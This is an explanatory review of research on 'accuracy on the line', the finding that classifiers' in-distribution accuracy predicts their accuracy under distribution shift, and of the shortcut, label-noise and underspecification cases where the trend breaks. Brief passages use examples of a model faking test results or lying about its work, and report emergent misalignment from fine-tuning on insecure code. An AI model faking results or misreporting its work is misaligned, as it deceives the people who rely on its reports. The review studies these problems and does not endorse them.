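# Predicting capable models' off-distribution behavior from in-distribution performance

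## What is accuracy on the line, and what would it let us predict?

Accuracy on the line is a pattern found by training many machine learning models on one collection of examples, then testing each on fresh examples from the same source and on examples from a different source. For many image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories such as "truck" or "frog"), a model's accuracy on the first test predicts its accuracy on the second almost exactly. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) named the pattern and tested it most broadly.

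Accuracy on the line is of interest beyond image classification. Developers cannot test a large language model on everything it will meet, so they release it based on a limited set of tests. If a language model's behavior in familiar settings predicted its behavior in new ones as closely as an image classifier's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on new data, developers could learn a lot from those tests about settings they had not tried. But the pattern has exceptions, some of them severe, and it is unclear whether honesty or obedience to limits would follow the pattern or be among the exceptions.

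### One point per model

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data. The usual example is a held-out test set, which developers set aside before training and later use to score the model. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, and the change in source is called a distribution shift. A shift can be slight, as when someone collects a second batch of photographs by the same procedure, or large, as when a wildlife photo classifier receives pictures from cameras in places absent from its training data.

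To study a distribution shift, researchers plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. A model that did equally well on both test sets would sit on the diagonal, but most models sit below it.

Researchers first saw the points form a straight line while studying a different problem. The field had tuned image classifiers for almost ten years against the same two benchmarks: CIFAR-10, which holds small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied. Conventional wisdom held that this had inflated the published scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, therefore rebuilt both test sets using the original image sources and labeling instructions. Every model lost accuracy on the new pictures. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%, and the team equates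 the ImageNet losses with about five years of progress in the field.

Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early deep network, ranked 64th on both the old and new ImageNet tests. A one-point accuracy gap between two models on an old test corresponded to a gap of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test. If the newer models had just adapted to the old test pictures, their advantage would have shrunk on new ones.

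### The probit scale

A straight line through raw percentages cannot hold everywhere. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 sets the new accuracy at 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, so a classifier with 40% on the old test would score below zero on the new one. The probit scale avoids the problem by stretching accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, then turns an accuracy into a position on an axis without ends: 50% lands at 0, 90% at 1.28, 99% at 2.33 and 99.9% at 3.09, while 0% and 100% lie infinitely far away. The step from 90% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to about 85%. With both axes on this scale, the line is

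Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

and it fitted the ImageNet models better than the raw percentages did, over a range from 21% to 83%. Some researchers use the closely related logit scale, with much the same result.

Recht and colleagues offer a small model of how the probit scale could straighten the points. Each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the set is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Applying Φ⁻¹ gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in s. The same holds for a second test set with its own mean and variance, so a classifier's probit accuracy on the second set is a linear function of its probit accuracy on the first, with slope √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and offset (μ₁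 − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). A negative offset means that the second set's pictures are harder on average, and a slope below 1 means that their difficulty varies more.

The team warns against taking this for the true explanation. It makes the strong assumption that one number, skill, captures every difference between classifiers that matters, so that all of them find the same pictures hard. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) make a related but weaker assumption, that two models' predictions agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply. They prove that a linear trend must then occur unless the shift is large.

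### More than 3,000 models

The linear trend on two rebuilt benchmarks might have been a special case. Miller and colleagues tested a much wider range of shifts, training more than 3,000 models and running about 100,000 evaluations, including those of copies saved during training. They summarize each linear fit by its R², the share of the variation in OOD results (on the probit scale) that the line explains. An R² of 1 would mean that every model falls exactly on the line.

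| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection by the same recipe | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another image source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
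| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects on new background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from cameras absent in training | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from cameras absent in training | 63 | 0.536 |

The trend in the bottom row is hardly precise. Noise may explain part of this, since many animal species have ten or fewer photographs in the test set and the score weights rare and common species equally. Wildlife has two rows because models first trained on ImageNet follow a different line from the rest.

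The line depended very little on how a model was produced, which is more impressive than any single R². Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 varied one factor at a time in training residual networks, a standard kind of neural network: the number of layers (18 to 101), the learning rate, or size of each adjustment during training (0.00001 to 10), the number of passes through the training data (1 to 350), and the number of training pictures (50,000 down to 1,000). Each change moved models along the line without shifting the line itself, with an R² of 0.99 in each experiment. Logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbor methods, which are older than deep networks and work quite differently, fell on the same line. So a half-trained network and a fully trained but crude classifier with equal ID accuracy will have nearly equal OOD accuracy.

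Theory had given no reason to expect this. The classical results on learning under distribution shift take the form

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the two distributions and d is some measure of the distance between them. Suppose the distance is 0.2. A model with 85% ID accuracy may then have any OOD accuracy from 65% to 100%, and the inequality puts no two models in the same place within that band. It can make OOD accuracy predictable only by forcing it to equal ID accuracy, whereas the measured lines lie well away from the diagonal and are predictable anyway. Some experiments had also found models with similar ID results and quite different OOD results. Such cases are real: on tissue slides from a hospital absent in training, for example, the trend all but disappears.

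### What a slope below 1 does to errors

For example, the line might have a slope of 0.7, the value in a simulation by Miller and colleagues, and an offset of zero. A model with 90% ID accuracy is at 1.28 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives roughly 0.90, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%. For a model with 99% ID accuracy, the probit value is 2.33, the product is 1.63, and the OOD accuracy is about 94.8%.

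Between these two models, the ID error rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, while the OOD error rate falls less than fourfold, from 18.5% to 5.2%. Whether the better model is more robust depends on how robustness is measured. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy halves, from 8.5 to 4.2 percentage points, and in this sense Recht's team could say that robustness improves with accuracy. But the ratio of OOD to ID errors rises from just under 2 to about 5, and it reaches 15 at 99.9% ID accuracy. The ratio matters more where each failure does harm, because a developer who uses the ID failure rate to estimate the OOD failure rate will be wrong by a larger factor with every improvement, even if the models fall exactly on the line.

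### Effective robustness

Since ID accuracy accounts for so much of OOD accuracy, a fair measure of robustness has to subtract it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the need with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B does slightly better on the shifted data, but it drops 14 points where A drops 5. Their remedy is effective robustness: how far a model's OOD accuracy lies above what the line predicts from its ID accuracy. In symbols,

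ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

where β is the line that they fit to ordinary models. On the slope-0.7 line, A should reach 72.2% and B 81.5%, so A has an effective robustness of +2.8 points and B of −5.5.

Positive effective robustness doesn't prove that a model is useful. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good classifier's predictions with random guesses can move it off the line. If the 99% model from the example above chooses among ten classes and guesses at random about one time in ten, its ID accuracy falls to 90% and its OOD accuracy to about 86%. This OOD accuracy is nearly five points above the line, but the model is worse than the original. For this reason, Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. Random guessing lowers OOD accuracy by more than eight points in this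 example, so its relative robustness is negative. For a good intervention, both measures should be positive.

The choice of ID test set also matters. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the version above "single-ID effective robustness" because it bases the expected OOD accuracy on a single ID test set. When the models being compared were trained on different data, it is unclear which model's ID test set to use.

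### The claim in its authors' own terms

Miller and colleagues say that a pair of distributions and a family of models have the α-approximate correlation property if a single increasing function predicts every model's OOD score from its ID score to within α. They conjecture that certain shifts, such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (its first re-collection) or ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, have this property with α = 1%, and that the function is a straight line on probit axes. The conjecture covers only models that minimize average error on the ID training data and learn from nothing else. They regard their experiments as evidence for the conjecture but do not claim to have proved it.

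If the property holds for the shifts that a model will meet, the model with the best ID score is also the best choice for those shifts. A training method adds robustness only if it produces models above the line, since ordinary gains in ID accuracy raise OOD accuracy anyway. Researchers who want to narrow the gap can leave aside changes that only move models along the line, as new network architectures seem to. The team adds that a linear trend on one shift is reason to expect a linear trend on similar shifts. This inference is the most useful in practice but also the least secure, because checking the property directly requires labeled examples from the new source, and a developer who has plenty of those has less need of a forecast.

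### Level, ranking, and behavior that nobody scored

"Predicting OOD behavior" can mean several things, and the evidence for them is of very different strength.

One use of the line is to predict the *level* of a known score, for example that a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original test set will have about 81.5% on the new one. This requires the line's slope and offset, which have to be estimated from earlier models scored on both test sets. Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidate photographs, varying only how readily human annotators had matched each photograph to its category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy changed by −11.8 points on one set, −3.2 on another and +2.1 on the last. On all three, the models' scores fit a straight line well when plotted against their original scores. Someone who knew in advance only that the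 trend would be linear could not have predicted whether average accuracy would fall by twelve points or rise by two.

A developer who only needs to rank two models doesn't need to know the slope, because any increasing relation between ID and OOD performance preserves their order. But some such relation has to exist. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), the networks had between 88% and 95% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the OOD test measured how well their internal features could be used to classify images from entirely different categories. Conventional ID measures only weakly predicted the result.

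Level and ranking both require a score that someone has defined and measured on ID data. But safety questions are often about whether a kind of behavior that nobody scored will appear, for instance whether a model with excellent results on programming tests will begin to lie about its work.

Accuracy on ImageNet measures capability, which is what a model can do when it tries. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. For example, a model may be able both to write a working program and to fake the test results, and how often it fakes them is a matter of propensity.

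In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) express the difference between capabilities and propensities mathematically. For a capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the sharpness of the transition, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one and rescale the product to peak at 1, so success is likely only when θ, now the model's propensity, lies inside a band. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with probability 50% and $500 with probability 1%. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a model that is too reckless or too timid won't choose it.

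A propensity has no direction that is better everywhere, whereas better classifiers scored higher on both axes of the scatter plots. Propensities can still be predictable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of language models toward either extreme of four propensities: a preference for red or blue, appetite for risk, sociability, and readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. The levels they estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. These traits are mild by the standards of safety research, and the team had a scale for each before the experiment began.

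Researchers have a poor record of predicting how models generalize when they haven't chosen beforehand what to measure. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, write that the research community has "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalize. One of their examples is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to broad misconduct. Language models given extra training on code with security holes also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. A plot of those models' OOD coding accuracy against their ID coding accuracy could have been perfectly straight and still given no warning of this, because neither axis measured conduct.

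## What separates the shifts where the trend holds from those where it breaks?

Even when both axes measure the same behavior, OOD accuracy doesn't always rise with ID accuracy. On some shifts the points scatter, and on others they slope downward, so that the models with the best ID accuracy have the worst OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues describe a simple mathematical setting in which the points must fall on a line. Removing its assumptions one at a time gives a first idea of what keeps a shift predictable, and most of the resulting failures also occur in real data.

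### A setting in which the line must appear

The setting has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, centered at μ for class +1 and at −μ for class −1. The classifiers are linear. Each has a list of d weights, θ, and answers +1 if the weighted sum θ·x is positive and −1 if it is negative.

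The shift replaces μ and σ with

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α rescales the distance between the two centers and γ rescales the spread of the clouds. Δ is a random direction in the d-dimensional space, with every direction equally likely, and β is how far the first center moves along it (the second moves the same distance the opposite way). Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues applies to any linear classifier whose weights do not depend on Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

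|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ)/d)

The left side is the classifier's distance, on the probit scale, from a line with slope α/γ. The right side is the upper bound on that distance, which shrinks as d grows. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of Δ.

A short calculation explains why. On inputs from the first class, θ·x has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The classifier is right when the sum is positive, which happens with probability Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)), and by symmetry it does equally well on the second class. The same calculation with μ′ and σ′ gives

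Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × cos(θ, Δ)

The cosine is 1 if the weights point the same way as the shift, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Two classifiers with equal ID accuracy can differ in OOD accuracy only if their cosines differ. In three dimensions the cosine could take almost any value, but when the number of dimensions d is very large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand, and the cosine's typical size is about 1/√d.

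Miller and colleagues simulated the setting with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. With a slope of 0.7, 90% ID accuracy again corresponds to 81.5% OOD accuracy, and if σ is 1, the theorem puts a classifier within about a tenth of a percentage point of that figure with 95% confidence. In the simulation, linear classifiers agreed well with the predicted line, as did nearest-neighbor classifiers, which the theorem doesn't cover. The setting is meant to be the simplest case that produces the same phenomena, including the exceptions, rather than a description of real photographs, which are far more complicated.

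### Removing the assumptions

The theorem needs the shift direction Δ to be independent of the classifier's weights θ. Suppose instead that an adversary knows the weights of the 90% classifier and picks the direction exactly opposite to them. The cosine between Δ and θ becomes −1, and OOD accuracy drops from 81.5% to about 65%. A second classifier with the same ID accuracy but weights at right angles to the first's stays at 81.5% under this shift, so the two end up about 16 points apart. Miller and colleagues compare this to adversarial robustness, meaning performance on inputs chosen to make the model fail, where models with similar ID accuracy differ widely depending on how they were trained. Even without an adversary, anything that ties the direction of the shift to what the models have learned will make the cosine large.

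The dependence can also help a model. Extra training data from another source may carry information about Δ, which can put the model above the line. The effect varies by dataset. ImageNet training puts wildlife classifiers on a separate line, but on satellite images and CIFAR-10 it only moves models along the usual one. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles teach models to ignore viewpoint. That would help with a wildlife camera in a new place but do little for satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

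A less obvious assumption is that the clouds are round. Real data vary much more in some directions than in others, and the pattern of this variation is called the covariance. Suppose two classifiers both have 90% ID accuracy. One relies on a feature with a mean of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 1, the other on a feature with a mean of 0.128 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so both means are 1.28 standard deviations from zero. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added to every feature, the first classifier's accuracy falls only to 89%, while the second's falls to about 66%, because the noise is three times as large as its feature's natural variation. If the noise were instead proportional to each feature's own variation, both would fall to 89%.

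Miller and colleagues tested this idea on real pictures, using the same collection of CIFAR-10 models with two kinds of added noise. With noise of equal strength in every direction, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose to 0.93. The amount of noise was about the same in both tests, so the size of a shift cannot be all that matters. The same artificial corruptions also give a closer linear fit on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and the team leaves the reason open.

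### A shortcut worked through by hand

In the Gaussian setting, all the classifiers' features are equally legitimate. Most discussion of broken trends concerns illegitimate features, called shortcuts or spurious correlations, which predict the right answer in training but may not elsewhere. For example, a grass background may predict "cow" in a set of photographs even though it has nothing to do with cows.

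A small example is enough to produce a rising or a falling trend. Suppose that a sound feature gives the right answer 75% of the time, in training and everywhere else, and that a shortcut is right 90% of the time in training. A model uses the shortcut on a share w of its inputs and the sound feature on the rest. Its ID accuracy is

0.75 × (1 − w) + 0.90 × w = 0.75 + 0.15w

so training that maximizes ID accuracy pushes w upward. If the shortcut is still right 80% of the time after the shift, OOD accuracy is 0.75 + 0.05w. If the shift mostly reverses the shortcut, so that it is right only 10% of the time, OOD accuracy is 0.75 − 0.65w.

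| Share of inputs decided by the shortcut | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, shortcut 80% reliable | OOD accuracy, shortcut 10% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 78.8% | 76.3% | 58.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10% |

For the same models, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy in the 80% case and falls steeply in the 10% case. The trend changes direction at 75%, the reliability of the sound feature. As long as the shortcut stays above that level, relying on it still improves accuracy after the shift, even though it is less reliable than in training. A rising trend is therefore no evidence that models have avoided shortcuts.

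The models in the table differ only in w. If models also differ in how well they use the sound feature, ID accuracy no longer determines OOD accuracy. For example, a model that ignores the shortcut and has improved its accuracy with the sound feature to 85% scores 85% both ID and OOD. A model that gets 75% with the sound feature but uses the shortcut on two thirds of its inputs also scores 85% ID, but its OOD accuracy is about 32% when the shortcut is reversed.

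Colored MNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits whose color predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses three versions of it. Color goes with the label in the same direction in two of them, at strengths of 90% and 80%, and the relation is reversed in the third, at 90%. Standard methods keep high accuracy on the first two versions and do poorly on the reversed one. Adding a version with the usual relation at 70% leaves a large gap between worst-case and typical accuracy. Adding one with the relation reversed at 80% brings the worst case much closer to the rest, as one would expect if what matters is information about the direction of the shift.

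### Tissue slides: the same score, and then anything

The most cited real-world exception is Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals. The classifier has to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumor, and the OOD test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%.

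No cause tested so far explains all of the scatter on Camelyon17. Averaging each model over ten training runs left the variation high, and starting from ImageNet-trained models did not tighten the relation. Strong data augmentation, meaning training on randomly altered copies of the pictures, reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it. The test data may also contribute, since patches from the same slide resemble each other and a large test set may therefore hold few independent examples. This idea was tested on versions of CIFAR-10 built from a few original pictures and many altered copies. Reducing the number of distinct test pictures increased out-of-distribution variation substantially more than reducing the number of distinct training pictures. Some of the scatter on Camelyon17 may thus come from how the test set samples the new hospital, and some from the models.

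On the models' side, the problem is usually called underspecification. Several models can fit the training data and the ID test but behave differently under a shift, and nothing in the training procedure selects the one that will do well. Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. They showed that changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a network's starting point and the order of its training examples, is enough to produce a range of accuracies on Camelyon17. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2019) also found large differences between copies of BERT, an early language model, trained with different seeds. The copies scored alike on the test that matched their training data but very differently on one built to expose shortcuts in reasoning about sentences.

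### Trends that run backward

Underspecification scatters the points but does not by itself explain a downward slope, and for some time researchers doubted that downward slopes occurred in real data. Florian Wenzel and colleagues (2022) trained many models on many data sets and found rising lines, vertical bands, flat bands of uniformly poor OOD accuracy and shapeless clouds, but never a case in which more accurate models were less robust.

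Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because of the models they chose. They took ten copies of one network, trained on Camelyon17 with only the random seed varied. For each copy, they froze everything except the last layer, retrained that layer with ten new seeds, and recorded ID and OOD accuracy after each of ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the two accuracies moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed.

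The ID differences among these ordinary models were small, and the pattern was hard to see. The team therefore added models from a second procedure, which trains 24 last layers at once and penalizes them for responding to the same features. Some of these models had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than the ordinary ones, which made the downward slope obvious. The plot also showed an upward slope, with ID and OOD accuracy improving together up to a point. Beyond that point, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

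When the team kept only the ordinary models trained for exactly ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the slope disappeared and the vertical band of the Wenzel study came back. This is good evidence that the choice of models can hide an inverse trend. The most visible part of the trend depends on a procedure designed to produce unusual classifiers, which few developers would use. But the team also ran standard training methods, without that procedure, on five other data sets and found inverse trends to varying degrees on four. One was waterbirds, in which the background of a photograph usually indicates the kind of bird. ID and OOD accuracy on waterbirds peaked at different points in training, so a developer who stopped at the best ID score would have missed the more robust model.

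To explain the slope, Teney and colleagues use a linear regression with two kinds of feature. Sound features have the same relation to the answer in ID and OOD data, while shortcut features are the answer plus noise, whose amount differs between ID and OOD data. They prove that if the noise changes enough, adding a shortcut feature lowers the model's ID error and raises its OOD error. On a scatter plot of OOD against ID accuracy, each added shortcut then moves the model right and down, as increasing w does in the table above.

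On Camelyon17, methods that build in additional knowledge of the task exceed both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy that the team obtained, so the trade-off is not inherent to the data set. The team says it cannot estimate how common inverse trends are. It claims only that no one can tell beforehand whether a given task will have one.

### Memorizing wrong labels

A shortcut can do little harm until something, such as wrong labels in the training data (label noise), pushes the model to use it. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until the networks fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label than the training data. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little label noise but became negatively correlated when there was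 more.

The second experiment used satellite images in 30 categories. The researchers tied the category to the region of the world in the training data, corrupted labels with probability 0.5, and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted the noisy training data perfectly, those with better ID accuracy had worse OOD accuracy. The trend was positive among models that perfectly fitted a clean version of the data. It was also positive, although weaker than with clean labels, when training on the noisy data stopped early or when the network was too small or too constrained to memorize everything. The region shortcut alone therefore did not reverse the trend, and further experiments suggested that noise alone did not either on these data.

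The mechanism is easiest to follow in a linear classifier with one feature that determines the true label and many irrelevant ones. The relevant feature cannot account for a wrong label, so the classifier has to put weight on irrelevant features to fit it. More wrong labels require weight on more irrelevant features. This does little damage while those features vary as they did in training, but a shift that changes them pushes the weighted sum off course. Sanyal's team proves that, if the shift acts only on irrelevant features and on average pushes against the classifier's weights, an input that the classifier had assigned to the positive class changes sides with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

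Γ = k(τg − C/k)²/(2s²M²)

In this formula, k is the number of irrelevant features in use, τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on them, g is the average push of the shift against those weights, s is the randomness of the shift, and C is the largest margin by which the classifier gets any input right. The result holds only when C is at most τgk. If τ and M are 1, g is 0.1, s is 0.2 and C is 5, the guaranteed failure rate is about 19% with 60 irrelevant features in use and about 96% with 100.

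The condition on g concerns the direction of the shift relative to the weights, which also mattered in the Gaussian setting. There the shift was almost certain to lie at right angles to the weights, but here it points against them, and the trend can break. Sanyal and colleagues varied this angle in a simulation with 300 features. With noisy labels, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated when the angle between the shift and the direction opposite to the weights was below 45 degrees, and the correlation became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. With clean labels, the angle did not change the sign of the trend.

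In the simulation, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because at a fixed rate of label noise a larger data set contains more wrong labels to memorize. But on CIFAR-10, a larger training set raised both accuracies along the usual trend line. The size of the effect in ordinary data is uncertain, because corrupting labels with probability 0.5 is extreme, and on Colored MNIST the trend stayed positive at low noise levels.

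### Do the usual benchmarks contain the shifts that would break the trend?

These results give some reason to doubt what the regular lines on so many benchmarks show, because if shortcuts are common, they should do visible harm more often. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most OOD test sets don't change the shortcuts in a way that would hurt accuracy. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold.

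An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition in words. After the shift, the shortcut's relation to the label must be reversed, or its signal must be sufficiently weak compared with the noise. In the toy example, a shortcut that is 10% reliable after the shift meets this condition, but one that is 80% reliable does not, because it is still more reliable than the sound feature.

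The 2025 audit covered data sets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of OOD tests. Most still showed accuracy on the line, and the authors conclude that such data sets are misspecified, meaning unsuited to measuring robustness to shortcuts. (Teney's group uses "misspecification" for a training objective that conflicts with OOD performance.) The audit lists the few data sets that meet the conditions, and the authors advise looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned changes in circumstances such as a pandemic.

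In the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Testing at a new hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment would not expose this flaw, but testing on undiagnosed patients would, and the model's answer matters most for them.

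A benchmark whose shortcuts still work after the shift is a poor test of what happens when they fail, but the audit doesn't show that such a benchmark is unrealistic, if that is what "misspecified" is taken to mean. The benchmark may still be a fair sample of the shifts that a particular model will meet, and for those the linear trend is a useful guide. The audit does undermine the argument that shortcuts are generally harmless because many existing benchmarks show a linear trend, since most of those benchmarks would have shown one whether or not shortcuts were harmless.

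### Falling trends inside rising ones

The trend can hold on a test set as a whole and break on part of it. In the toy models, suppose the shortcut is 90% reliable on 85% of the test pictures and 10% reliable on the other 15%. Its average reliability is 78%, just above the sound feature's 75%. Accuracy on the whole set is therefore 0.75 + 0.03w, which rises with ID accuracy, while accuracy on the 15% is 0.75 − 0.65w, which falls steeply as ID accuracy rises.

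Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched real test sets for such subsets. Their method, OODSelect, starts with many models trained on the same ID data and a record of which OOD examples each model classified correctly. For a chosen subset size, it searches for the examples that minimize the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the subset. Checking every subset is infeasible, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step, with a penalty for straying from the chosen size. The researchers used separate groups of models to find the subset, tune the method and measure the final correlation, so the reported correlation comes from models not used in the selection.

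| Test set | Full OOD set | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower | Share of full set | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, one unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| Everyday objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
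| Camelyon17, another unseen hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. At the other extreme, only a small subset of the sketches had a clearly negative correlation, and the correlation was already about zero once the subset reached 60% of the set.

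An optimizer that searches for examples that break the trend will tend to find some, so the researchers ran several checks. The strong positive correlation remained in random subsets. Repeating the search with entirely different network designs in the selection and test groups weakened the effect but did not remove it. Wrong labels in the test set could also explain the result, because a better classifier disagrees with a wrong label more often. The researchers therefore selected the examples that models misclassified most often, where wrong labels should be concentrated, and found a correlation near zero. This check is sensible but indirect, because it cannot show that the examples OODSelect chose have correct labels.

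The evidence that shortcuts cause the inverse trends is also indirect. In the X-ray subset, certain diseases of the lining of the lung made up 68% of cases, compared with 61% in the full set, and there were significant differences by sex and race. The selected wildlife photographs tended to be infrared or to show partly hidden animals, while the rejected ones, like the training data, showed animals in the center of the frame in daylight. These descriptions are plausible, but they don't identify a particular feature that the models misuse. AI models asked to describe the subsets gave inconsistent results, and for tissue slides the team doubts that a description in words is possible.

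Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, without further training on these data sets. These models' ID and OOD accuracies were positively correlated on the same subsets (0.62 to 1.00). The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because both the ID and OOD sets may be unfamiliar to such a model, or both may have been in its training data. The result does suggest that the inverse subsets are difficult for models that learned a particular task from a particular source, rather than simply being strange pictures.

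It is less clear how much of the familiar trend depends on averaging. One version of the paper by Salaudeen and colleagues says the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation, while the abstract in the conference proceedings says it "can be" one. The table supports the weaker wording better, since the share of examples involved ranges from 6% to 77%. One could also object that a correlation that holds on average is not spurious in any useful sense, which is fair for someone who cares about the average. But the more accurate models do worse on X-rays of patients with diseases of the lung lining, so the average trend is misleading for those patients.

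### What the broken cases have in common

The size of a shift does not seem to be the main factor in whether the trend holds. In the noise experiment on CIFAR-10, two kinds of noise of similar magnitude gave R² values of 0.44 and 0.93. In the Gaussian setting, the classifiers still fall on a line when the clouds move very close together (a small α), though the line has a shallow slope. Teney and colleagues do arrange the patterns roughly by shift size, with rising lines for mild shifts, scattered or falling points for larger ones and uniformly poor accuracy for extreme ones, but they call the ordering informal.

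Reversing a shortcut is not enough to break the trend. Suppose that every model uses a shortcut on exactly 20% of its inputs, that the shortcut is 90% reliable in distribution, and that the models differ only in p, their accuracy on the other 80%. Their ID accuracy is 0.8p + 0.18. If the shift makes the shortcut 10% reliable, their OOD accuracy is 0.8p + 0.02. Every model loses 16 points, so their order stays the same and ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy perfectly.

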